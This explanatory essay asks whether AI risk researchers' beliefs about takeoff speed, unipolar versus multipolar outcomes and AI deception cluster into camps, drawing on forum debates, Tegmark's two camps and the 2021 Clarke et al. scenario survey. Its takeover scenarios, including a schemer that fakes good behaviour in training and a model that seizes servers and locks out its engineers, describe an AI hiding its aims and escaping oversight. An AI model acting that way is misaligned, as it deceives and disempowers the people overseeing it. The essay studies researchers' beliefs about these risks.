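# Do AI Risk Researchers' Beliefs about Takeoff, Polarity and Deception Cluster by Camp?

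## Three beliefs about AI takeover and what it means for them to cluster

Some researchers expect that AI systems will one day be able to take control of the future away from people. They worry mainly about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These researchers disagree about three aspects of a takeover: how quickly AI would advance beyond human ability (takeoff), whether one system or many would end up holding power (polarity), and whether the AI would hide its aims until nobody could stop it (deception).

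In public debate, beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception often seem to come in bundles. People who expect a sudden takeoff are said to also expect a single AI to win out after deceiving its testers. If that's right, it affects how much weight agreement among researchers deserves. Fifty people with the same three views may have each weighed the evidence independently, or they may have learned all three views from the same teacher.

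### Takeoff, polarity and deception

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. For example, a laboratory's system might match its best engineers in March and, by May, produce work that no human expert in any field can follow. A slow takeoff lasts years or more. AI might move from junior to senior jobs in one industry after another over fifteen years, giving laws and rival products time to adjust.

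People use these words loosely. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a post that collects the competing meanings, grew out of its author's repeated experience of asking what people meant by "fast" or "slow" and getting an unexpected answer. Part of the trouble is that one word carries several claims. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, pulled five of them apart:

- a fast takeoff;
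- a discontinuous takeoff, much faster than past trends would have predicted;
- a concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else;
- an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven feedback makes AI progress explosive;
- recursive self-improvement, in which a particular system keeps upgrading itself.

A takeoff can be fast without having any of the other properties. Tom Davidson's Compute-Centric Framework, a forecasting model summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, predicts a fast but continuous takeoff.

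Concentrated takeoff is the hardest item to interpret in a survey because it already includes a claim about polarity. If a questionnaire defined fast takeoff as one project pulling ahead of the rest, respondents who expected fast takeoff would also appear to expect a single winner, but only because of the wording.

Polarity concerns who holds decisive power afterwards. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or project does, such as a single company's model that controls every important army and power grid. In a multipolar outcome, power is spread over many systems or projects. For example, thousands of systems might run firms and ministries, with none able to overrule the others. Humans could lose control in either case. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their fate to humans even though no single human rules the world.

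Deception means that a misaligned AI hides its aims from its overseers until it is able to pursue them. For example, a model behaves as its engineers want for two years, gains control of the company's servers and then locks them out. Without deception, things can still go wrong in plain view. For instance, AI systems told to maximise fish catches strip the sea, and governments that depend on the income let them continue. The argument for expecting deception is that a capable system would understand what its testers were looking for, and would have a motive to show it to them if it wanted to be deployed.

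Wording matters for this belief too, because a researcher who says that models will deceive us could mean either of two kinds of AI. Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), separates AIs that play along with training to collect the reward on offer from "schemers", which play along to gain power later. Only schemers are deceptive in the sense just given.

### Eight combinations

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, and a takeover isn't hard to imagine under any of them.

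| | The AI hides its aims | The AI does not hide its aims |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, unipolar | One system fakes good behaviour, then seizes control within weeks | One system outgrows its makers within weeks and openly pursues a badly chosen goal |
| Fast, multipolar | Several rival systems leap ahead within months, all biding their time | Several systems leap ahead within months and run industry for output that people don't need |
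| Slow, unipolar | One trusted system gains on its rivals for years, then turns | One firm's system absorbs its rivals over many years, with everyone watching |
| Slow, multipolar | Many trusted systems spread through the economy and turn during a crisis | Many systems gradually take over decisions, chasing targets that miss what people want |

A package is a set of answers that people hold together. The best-known package is fast, unipolar and deceptive. In it, a single system conceals its goals, quickly surpasses human ability and takes over before anyone can respond. The usual alternative is slow and multipolar, with many systems taking on more and more of the world's work until people can't take back control. This second package doesn't specify whether the systems are deceptive, so it covers two of the eight cells.

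Beliefs cluster when a person's answer to one question helps predict their answers to the others. Some combinations of answers are then more common, and others rarer, than they would be if the answers were unrelated. Suppose 60% of researchers expect a fast takeoff, 50% a unipolar outcome and 40% deception. If the answers were unrelated, about 12% of researchers (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) would hold all three beliefs. A survey that found 30% would be evidence of clustering, but one that found 13% would not.

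A combination of beliefs that no researcher holds may still describe a possible outcome. In Andrew Critch's "Flash economy" story, takeoff is fast and multipolar, with several systems becoming superintelligent over a few months, slowly enough for abilities to spread between them. Daniel Kokotajlo has described the reverse, a gradual takeoff that one system eventually wins.

### Events, minds and populations

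To say that these beliefs cluster is to say that people who expect a fast takeoff also tend to expect a unipolar outcome. This is easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that a fast takeoff may make a unipolar outcome more likely, because rivals have less time to copy the leader. The other is that a researcher who came to expect a faster takeoff might then raise her estimate of a unipolar outcome. The beliefs could cluster, or fail to, whether or not either of these claims is true.

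Researchers can all see a connection between two beliefs without those beliefs correlating across the group. Suppose every researcher agrees that a unipolar outcome has an 80% chance after a fast takeoff and a 20% chance after a slow one. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 10% chance should then give a unipolar outcome 26%, and someone who gives fast takeoff 90% should give it 74%. The two beliefs correlate because the researchers share an argument but disagree about takeoff. If they all gave fast takeoff exactly 50%, they would all give a unipolar outcome 50% as well, and there would be no correlation. Beliefs can also correlate strongly without anyone connecting them. Newcomers at one organisation might absorb "fast" and "unipolar" from the same mentor as two separate facts, while newcomers elsewhere absorb "slow" and "multipolar".

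Psychologists who study political opinion face the same problem. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, point out that a one-off survey mixes differences between people with variation within each person, in proportions nobody can observe. Mark Brandt gets around this by asking people directly how their beliefs connect, as he explained in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*. Participants imagine that they support one policy and rate how likely they would be to support another, for every pair among ten or so attitudes. The connections they report don't necessarily match those found across society. No published survey of AI risk researchers includes a task like this for takeoff, polarity and deception, so a correlation among these beliefs is, by itself, weak evidence of how any one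 researcher reasons.

### Camps, and a general scale of worry

A camp is a group of researchers who share both a package of beliefs and a social tie, such as an employer, a mentor or an online forum. Commentators write as if such groups exist. Astral Codex Ten, for example, contrasts the "school of futurism" at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, with a "Yudkowsky school", named after the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. But correlated beliefs alone don't show that there are camps, since people who have never met could arrive at the same package from the same books. Colleagues could also hold quite different beliefs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Their remark is general and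 doesn't cover polarity or deception, but it is a reason not to infer a person's views from their employer.

These beliefs could also correlate simply because some people are more worried about AI than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts in the "controllable tool" cluster thought of future AIs as tools without goals of their own, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Experts in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously. These clusters look to me like two ends of one scale, from relaxed to alarmed. The survey didn't ask about takeoff speed or polarity.

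Researchers commonly treat bundled beliefs as signs of one underlying trait. *The structure of mass political belief systems* gives religious belief, conspiracy theories and the political left and right as examples, but argues that this reading is too simple for politics. If general worry determines people's beliefs about AI risk, alarmed people should give the more frightening answer to every question. If the beliefs come in packages instead, two people can be equally sure of catastrophe and still disagree about all three of takeoff, polarity and deception. One way to remove the effect of general worry is to ask people to assume that a catastrophe has happened and then say how it happened, as a survey of existential-risk researchers published in 2021 did.

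### Converse on why beliefs go together

The study of such patterns takes the term "constraint" from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). Converse used it to mean how well we could predict a person's other beliefs from one we already know, which is the same thing as clustering. He also used it in a second, dynamic sense, to mean how likely a change in one belief is to force a change in another within a single mind.

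Converse traced constraint among beliefs to three sources, of which logic is the narrowest. For example, nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better-balanced budget. Beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception don't logically constrain one another in this way, since all eight combinations are coherent.

Psychological constraint is looser, and comes from arguments that feel compelling but aren't proofs. A few "crowning postures", such as the social Darwinist's belief in the survival of the fittest, can tie together many narrower opinions. In AI risk, the conviction that intelligence is an extremely powerful force might play a similar role, because it makes a runaway takeoff, a single winner and successful deception by an AI all easier to believe in.

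One form of social constraint arises because people in the same position share interests and information, and so end up with similar sets of beliefs. In the other, a small number of creative thinkers spread beliefs in what Converse called "packages", which their audience comes to see as natural wholes. It is much easier to learn which beliefs go together than why they do, so more people learn the package than the reasons for it.

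Converse thought that social sources did the most to make beliefs cluster and logic the least. The American temperance movement, for example, seemed in his day to belong with the small-town Republican right, yet some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, on equally well-argued grounds. So a persuasive argument for holding certain beliefs together doesn't show that people hold them together because of it.

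His survey figures also show how much constraint varies with involvement in a subject. Among candidates for the US Congress in 1958, the average association between positions on different domestic issues was 0.53; among the general public it was 0.23. AI risk researchers resemble the candidates because they think about their subject all the time, so one would expect their beliefs to be fairly tightly bundled. But these figures don't show which source of constraint made the candidates' positions more tightly linked. In an experiment Converse cites, students answered a questionnaire containing scattered pieces of syllogisms, and thinking about the subject was enough to make their answers more consistent a week later, though nobody had pointed out the connections.

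### Measuring a correlation

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two answers rise and fall together across people. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises, along a straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both always rise together, along a straight line). Here are the probabilities, in per cent, that six invented researchers give to each of three outcomes.

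| Respondent | Fast takeoff | Unipolar | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| F | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Each column averages 50. To get r for takeoff and polarity, take each person's distance from the two averages and multiply. A is 40 below on takeoff and 30 below on polarity, which gives +1,200; F is 40 above and 30 above, which also gives +1,200. Over all six people the products add up to 3,400. Dividing by a measure of how spread out the answers are brings the result onto the scale from −1 to 1:

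$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{3400}{\sqrt{5200 \times 2800}} \approx 0.89$$

Takeoff and deception, by contrast, have an r of exactly 0, as do polarity and deception. So in this group, beliefs about takeoff and polarity are strongly correlated, but the three beliefs don't cluster together. However, A and F, who disagree most about takeoff, are the two who most expect deception. r misses this pattern because it only measures linear relationships. It also can't distinguish two tight groups at opposite ends from people spread evenly between them, so a high r is not enough to show that there are camps.

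Six people are far too few, of course. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, calculated so that in repeated samples about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The most common method, according to *Underestimation of Pearson’s product moment correlation statistic*, goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1925. It converts r to a new scale on which the errors follow a bell curve:

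$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

where n is the number of people. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, then convert both ends back to r. For the six invented researchers the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.99. For surveys of a more realistic size it looks like this:

| People surveyed | Interval if r = 0 | Interval if r = 0.3 | Interval if r = 0.5 |
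|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 75 | −0.23 to 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With 75 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with no relation (the confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.41), and an observed correlation of zero doesn't rule out a modest true correlation in either direction. A survey of this size could detect strong clustering but couldn't reliably distinguish weak clustering from none.

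In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) describe a real personality questionnaire in which the correlation r was 0.69 after 20 participants but 0.26 after 274. They concluded from simulations that a typical study needs close to 250 people for a stable estimate. In *corEvol*, the repository with the corrected code, nicebread reports that a misplaced parenthesis in the original code set the tolerated error on the scale of r instead of Fisher's scale, so 250 is best taken as a rough guide.

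Fisher's formula also makes small surveys look more precise than they are. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains that the formula assumes the two answers follow a joint normal distribution and that respondents are independent of each other. Probabilities that cluster near 0 and 100 fit the first assumption poorly, but the second is the bigger problem for AI risk. *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction* applies the same formula to animal and plant breeding data and notes that independence fails there. It probably also fails among researchers who share mentors and employers. Ten people who took their views from one teacher provide less information than ten who formed their views alone, so if independence fails, the correct interval is wider than the table shows.

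## The view that AI risk researchers fall into camps

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees and published answers from 59 of them, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. Readers objected that the attendees came mostly from one part of the field. In the argument that followed, several readers described the camps they thought the field contained.

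### The 2026 comment thread

The first objection came from someone the organiser addressed as Jan, probably Jan Kulveit, who studies how agents with limited rationality behave and interact. Jan wrote that the summit had selected heavily for "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Constellation is a shared workspace in Berkeley, and Trajan House is an office building in Oxford.

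Jan guessed that this cluster does about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk, but gave no calculation. He also described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who already lean towards a set of ideas, tell them to read memos by central members of the cluster, poll them, and then present the results as what the field's leaders believe.

The organiser accepted that the summit selected for a certain outlook, as one would expect of an event about existential risk, but thought Jan overstated the influence of the memos. The team at first highlighted some memos but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos then ranked poorly. Many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos. If so, the memos can't explain much of the agreement, but the choice of whom to invite still could.

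Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI governance at OpenAI, thought the organiser had misread Jan. Plenty of people claim to care about existential risk without belonging to the EA/Constellation cluster, and Ngo listed five other clusters that do:

- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works;
- Pause AI, a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced AI;
- academic machine learning;
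- multi-agent or sociopolitical safety, which Ngo called not very well defined, and where he put both Jan and himself;
- Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, whose cluster is more positive about racing to build advanced AI. Ngo added that he wasn't claiming a coherent worldview lay behind this.

One attendee replied that about two and a half of the five clusters were decently represented at the summit. Ngo preferred the stricter test of whether the organisers had invited the biggest critics of the consensus from each cluster, such as Yudkowsky for MIRI and Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning. He did not know the guest list, but expected the summit to get a medium score.

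A survey's measure of clustering depends heavily on whom it invites. If most respondents come from one camp, their answers won't vary much, and correlations among those answers could be weak even if the field's camps are sharply separated.

Readers had made a similar complaint about *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a set of interviews with 17 experts. One thought the interviewees came overwhelmingly from AI companies, Open Philanthropy and its close allies, and that such people are generally more optimistic than those at MIRI or Conjecture, an AI safety company. The interviewer had approached people at MIRI, but none was available. Another reader doubted that a "representative sample" of this field means anything. The sample could cover everyone who has ever worked on AI safety, or it could be weighted by researchers' influence or by how much the person choosing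 it respects their judgement. These methods would give different answers, so anyone who believes in camps has to choose one before estimating how big each camp is.

### Other maps of the field

Ngo had earlier divided up the field in *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, which names central members of each cluster. It covers people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

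The MIRI cluster (Yudkowsky, Nate Soares) thinks catastrophe is very likely. Its reasons include deception and instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with almost any goal would find power useful. The structural risk cluster (Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch) also thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, but worries about interactions among many AI systems and about pressures outside the training process that select for some systems over others. The Constellation cluster (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky) is more optimistic than either and pays more attention to power-seeking AI than the structural risk cluster does.

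Two other clusters are closer to ordinary AI research. People in the prosaic cluster (Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever) trust experiments on real models, are sceptical of purely conceptual arguments and tend to expect advanced AI soon. Those in the mainstream cluster (Scott Aaronson, David Bau) typically worry more about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI.

The MIRI and structural risk clusters both expect a catastrophe but disagree about how it would happen. This disagreement is better evidence that beliefs come in packages than a ranking from calm to alarmed would be, because such a ranking would put the two clusters near each other.

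But Ngo's two lists don't match. Hendrycks is central to structural risk in one and represents academic machine learning in the other. Pause AI and Anthropic each have a cluster in the 2026 thread but not in the earlier list. Some of these differences may be due to changes in the field, and some are probably because the boundaries are a judgement call. The earlier list comes with a warning that any such division loses a lot of information.

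In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user aog wrote, "Views on AGI seem suspiciously correlated to me". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) To aog, these views seem to spread more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning. aog identifies two especially influential "scenes". One includes MIRI, LessWrong and Pause AI, and its members think the risk is high and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Constellation, Anthropic and two safety research organisations, Redwood and METR, and its members work on practical safety techniques alongside the AI companies.

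The post mainly praises a third scene, around the research institute Epoch. That scene's ideas include long timelines, a slow takeoff, explosive growth eventually, optimism about alignment and concern about overregulation. aog thinks each of a scene's ideas makes more sense to someone who already accepts the rest, and that members of a scene feel less pressure to defer to people who don't share their assumptions. One reader pointed out that few of these ideas were new. Epoch had put together a new package of positions on questions that mostly came from MIRI and LessWrong.

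Other readers disagreed about how to draw the clusters. One thought Google DeepMind's safety researchers were at least as close to the Constellation cluster as Anthropic's were, and that Anthropic as a whole thinks very differently from Constellation and gives little credence to misalignment risk. Another preferred to treat DeepMind, Constellation and Anthropic as three clusters. A third preferred to keep DeepMind's safety team and Constellation together, expecting that people within each group differ more than the two groups do on average. aog agreed that one could draw the clusters at many levels of detail, and had already said that most people within a cluster disagree on many important questions.

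Despite these disputes, several observers draw a similar division. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces AI safety to two "throughlines", one from Yudkowsky and LessWrong and the other from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and effective altruism. Ngo, aog and the critic of the 17 interviews separate roughly the same two circles, as do Astral Codex Ten's "schools". This agreement is some evidence that the division is real. It would be stronger evidence if the observers were independent, but they write for overlapping audiences in a small community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and talk of camps could easily spread through it.

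### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposed a simpler division, writing that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically say that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable because of capitalism, competition with China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says not to race, because the result would be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines.

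His evidence was who had signed two public statements. People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and none did.

A missing signature is hard to interpret, though. One commenter, apparently an OpenAI employee, declined to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban might push development into secret. Another person had signed in 2023 but declined in 2025, mainly because they doubted that such a decision should be settled by popular vote. A person at a leading company told Tegmark they would have signed if they hadn't feared the professional consequences. None of these people's choices depended on how fast they expected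 takeoff to be or whether they thought AI would deceive us.

Many commenters easily sorted themselves into A or B, which is some evidence for Tegmark's division. Others rejected the choice. One wanted to try hard for global coordination while also investing in safety in case it fails, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally. Another supported Camp B but expected it to lose, so worked on alignment in the hope that Camp A wouldn't kill everyone.

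Several people also objected to the exercise itself, because they worried that asking readers which side they were on would harden a policy disagreement into two tribes. One of them thought there were currently no tribes, only confused people in a complex domain who had taken different sides on one policy question and could still change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, called the framing counterproductive and proposed an alternative. A defender of the original framing answered that the two groups want incompatible things, and that treating them as allies had hidden this.

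The person who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* to the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism was in Camp A, and for that reason no longer really identified with the movement. If people choose their company by camp, a division over strategy could become a social one, and the beliefs within each group might then grow more alike.

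### What the camps are said to believe

If these groups are camps in the full sense, their members should share views on takeoff, polarity and deception as well as an office or a forum. The table shows how much the descriptions above cover those views.

| Group | What observers say sets it apart | Takeoff | Polarity | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Very high estimates of risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A main reason for concern |
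| Structural or multi-agent | Risks from many interacting systems | Not mentioned | Probably multipolar (inferred) | Not mentioned |
| Constellation | More optimism; attention to power-seeking AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Pause AI | Halting AI development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Prosaic | Experiments on real models; short timelines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
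| Anthropic | More positive about racing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Academic or mainstream | Usual machine-learning methods; more worry about misuse | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Epoch | Long timelines; optimism about alignment | Slow | Not mentioned | Probably not expected (inferred) |

"Not mentioned" means that the observers left the belief out, though the members may well have views on it. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued about takeoff in public for years. Short timelines don't imply a view on takeoff speed, because someone can expect advanced AI within three years and still expect a slow takeoff afterwards.

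The multi-agent group shows why guessing at the empty cells is risky, since an interest in many interacting systems is compatible with either fast or slow takeoff. Kulveit posted *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development* in January 2025, and its title suggests a slow takeoff. But Critch, whom Ngo counted in the structural risk cluster, wrote the "Flash economy" story, where takeoff is fast. A story isn't a forecast, so this doesn't prove that the two men disagree.

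Tegmark's scheme divides the field by strategy, and aog's does so in large part, but strategy is a poor guide to beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception. One commenter chose Camp B because the race could only end with the winner, or the winner's AI, holding total power over humanity, which is a unipolar expectation. Someone who wants a responsible company to win the race may be assuming the same thing, since winning matters most if the winner takes everything. People who expect many systems to erode human control over decades could also want a pause, because no single careful company could prevent that outcome.

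Knowing a researcher's employer isn't enough to identify their beliefs either. By one account above, Anthropic's safety researchers think much like people at Constellation, but the company as a whole does not, so "works at Anthropic" covers at least two outlooks. A workplace label such as Constellation shows who talks to whom informally, which helps explain how beliefs might spread but not what those beliefs are.

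The published maps therefore show social ties much better than they show packages of beliefs. MIRI comes closest to having a package, with deception among its reasons for concern, and Epoch has a stated view on takeoff. No group on these lists has a stated position on all three questions, though that may only be because the observers cared more about strategy and overall risk. Still, the maps don't show the field dividing into one camp that expects a fast takeoff, a unipolar outcome and deceptive AI, and another that expects a slow takeoff and a multipolar outcome.

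### What the camp view predicts

One reader of aog's post complained that the claim of suspiciously correlated views seemed hard to disprove, and asked what it meant. The claim can be made testable. In its simplest version, two equally large camps give opposite answers on takeoff, polarity and deception. If so, the three beliefs should correlate strongly, few people should combine answers from both camps, and people's answers should match their affiliation.

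How strong and how few depends on how closely members stick to their camp's line. Suppose each person gives the camp's answer with probability *p*, separately on each question. The share of people who answer both "fast" and "unipolar" is then ½*p*² + ½(1 − *p*)². If the answers were unrelated it would be ¼. Working through the formula for the correlation coefficient gives

$$r_{\text{two beliefs}} = (2p-1)^2, \qquad r_{\text{camp and belief}} = 2p-1, \qquad \text{mixed packages} = 3p(1-p)$$

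where a mixed package is any combination that matches neither camp's line on all three questions.

| Chance of giving the camp's answer | Correlation between two beliefs | Correlation between camp and belief | People with mixed packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 27% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 14% |

Camps produce the tight clustering people usually imagine only if their members almost always follow the camp's line. Even if members follow it 80% of the time, two beliefs correlate at only 0.36 and nearly half the field holds a mix of the camps' views. A modest correlation in a survey therefore doesn't rule out camps, and neither does meeting a few people with unusual combinations of beliefs.

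If camps explain why these beliefs cluster, affiliation should predict each belief better than the beliefs predict one another, and the correlations should disappear among members of a single camp. If the beliefs instead go together because people find the same arguments convincing, or because some people are more worried in general, then two members of the same camp who disagree about takeoff should tend to disagree about polarity or deception as well. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would need to record where people work or who taught them.

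With more than two camps, as in most of the lists above, even strong correlations are no longer guaranteed. Imagine four equal camps whose members all follow their own line:

- fast, unipolar, deceptive;
- fast, multipolar, not deceptive;
- slow, unipolar, not deceptive;
- slow, multipolar, deceptive.

Across the whole field, the correlation between any two of these beliefs is exactly zero, even though knowing a person's camp is enough to predict all three answers. Two of the three predictions therefore apply only to the version of the view with two camps. The third, that beliefs are linked to affiliation, holds for any number of camps, as long as the camps hold different sets of beliefs.

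People already rely on that link informally. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a forum user guessed researchers' survey answers from their employers, and put the average estimate of existential risk at MIRI at about 50%. That guess was about overall risk. If the camp view also holds for takeoff, polarity and deception, someone who knows only where a researcher works or who trained them should guess the researcher's views on those three topics better than someone who knows only the average for the field.

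## The 2021 survey of existential-risk researchers

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett measured how much specialists disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen. They contacted 135 prominent researchers in August 2020. Some were independent, and the rest worked at organisations concerned with AI safety or governance, such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five (56%) responded, and a summary of the results came out in June 2021.

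Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give the probability that it had happened in each of five ways or in some other way. This design removes differences in how likely respondents thought such a catastrophe was, which were large. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the unpublished full paper, their estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%.

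The table compares the wording of the five scenarios with the three beliefs.

| Scenario | What happens | Takeoff | Polarity | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Fast | Unipolar | Not mentioned |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Not mentioned | Multipolar | Not mentioned |
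| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | Not mentioned | Probably multipolar | Not mentioned |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

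The first scenario is named after a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Clarke and colleagues later thought the name was a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is the one most people remember. The influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios come from Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.

### Similar averages, different people

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". The means were higher (15% to 18% for the five, 25% for "other") because some people gave very high answers. So the group as a whole had no favourite. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes this as surprising. Its author had expected war and misuse to rank highest, because people could do terrible things with AI before the more speculative scenarios had a chance to happen.

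Individual respondents were much more opinionated than the averages suggest. Of the 75 respondents, 96% gave a probability of 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Nobody can consistently give 70% to two competing scenarios, so these were probably at least five different people.

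Three quarters of respondents gave "Superintelligence", the fast, unipolar scenario, no more than 20% of the total, and the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%. The median respondent put 50% on the three scenarios involving misaligned AI combined, and the rest on war, misuse and "other".

Some respondents described what they meant by "other", and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. The category may also have been large because the questionnaire defined an AI catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That definition includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented, though it's unclear whether respondents read it that way.

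Respondents were also unsure of their answers. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be of the odds on a fair die), and the median was 2.

The survey found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first, rather than become sceptical of fast takeoff. If people had a share of the total risk in mind, their answers could also have fallen because they learned of new risks. Imagine a researcher who gives "Superintelligence" a 6% chance and all other AI catastrophes 4%, so that "Superintelligence" is 60% of the risk. If she later reads about a route to war that she hadn't considered, and gives it 5%, the share drops to 6/15,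 or 40%, although she hasn't changed her mind about takeoff. Many respondents must have had this experience, since almost all the rival scenarios had only become prominent in the previous four years or so.

### What six polarised camps would look like

Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a person's answer and the group's mean. It ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across scenarios and was 13 points for "Superintelligence". For comparison, they imagined a field split evenly into six camps, each putting 100% on a different option.

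In such a field, one sixth of people give any particular scenario 100% and the rest give it 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The scenario's supporters are 83.3 points from the mean and everyone else is 16.7 points from it. The mean absolute deviation is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 83.3 + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 16.7 \approx 27.8$$

No other set of answers with a mean of 16.7% could produce a larger deviation, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. The observed deviations were between about a third and two thirds of this maximum.

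That rules out six camps of people who are each certain of one scenario, but members of a camp needn't be that certain. If the members of each camp put 56% on their favourite option and divided the rest equally, every other option would get about 9%, and the mean absolute deviation would be 13 points, the same as for "Superintelligence". A field with no camps could also produce 13 points, if many people gave low answers and steadily fewer gave higher ones.

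The quartiles are more informative. In both of these imaginary six-camp fields, each scenario gets the same low number from five sixths of people, so its first and third quartiles are equal. In the survey they were 15 to 31 points apart. Respondents therefore didn't divide into six equal camps with one favourite scenario each, but they may have divided in other ways. For example, if half the field gave "Superintelligence" 5% and the other half gave it 20%, the quartiles would be exactly those in the survey.

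The more serious limitation is that both measures describe one scenario at a time. They can show that people disagree about "Superintelligence", but correlations are needed to show whether the people who favour it also share views about war or influence-seeking AIs.

### The correlations between scenarios

The published summary didn't include any correlations. Rob Bensinger, who had recently run his own survey on AI risk, asked in the comments whether there were strong ones. Clarke replied with a list of coefficients for pairs of scenarios. Mirrored copies of the discussion are missing the list but include his conclusion that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios".

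Clarke found no correlations he considered strong, which is evidence against the field being split into one tight camp that expected "Superintelligence" and another that expected Christiano's two scenarios. If it were, people who gave a high probability to "Superintelligence" would have given low ones to the other two, producing strong negative correlations that a survey of this size could have detected.

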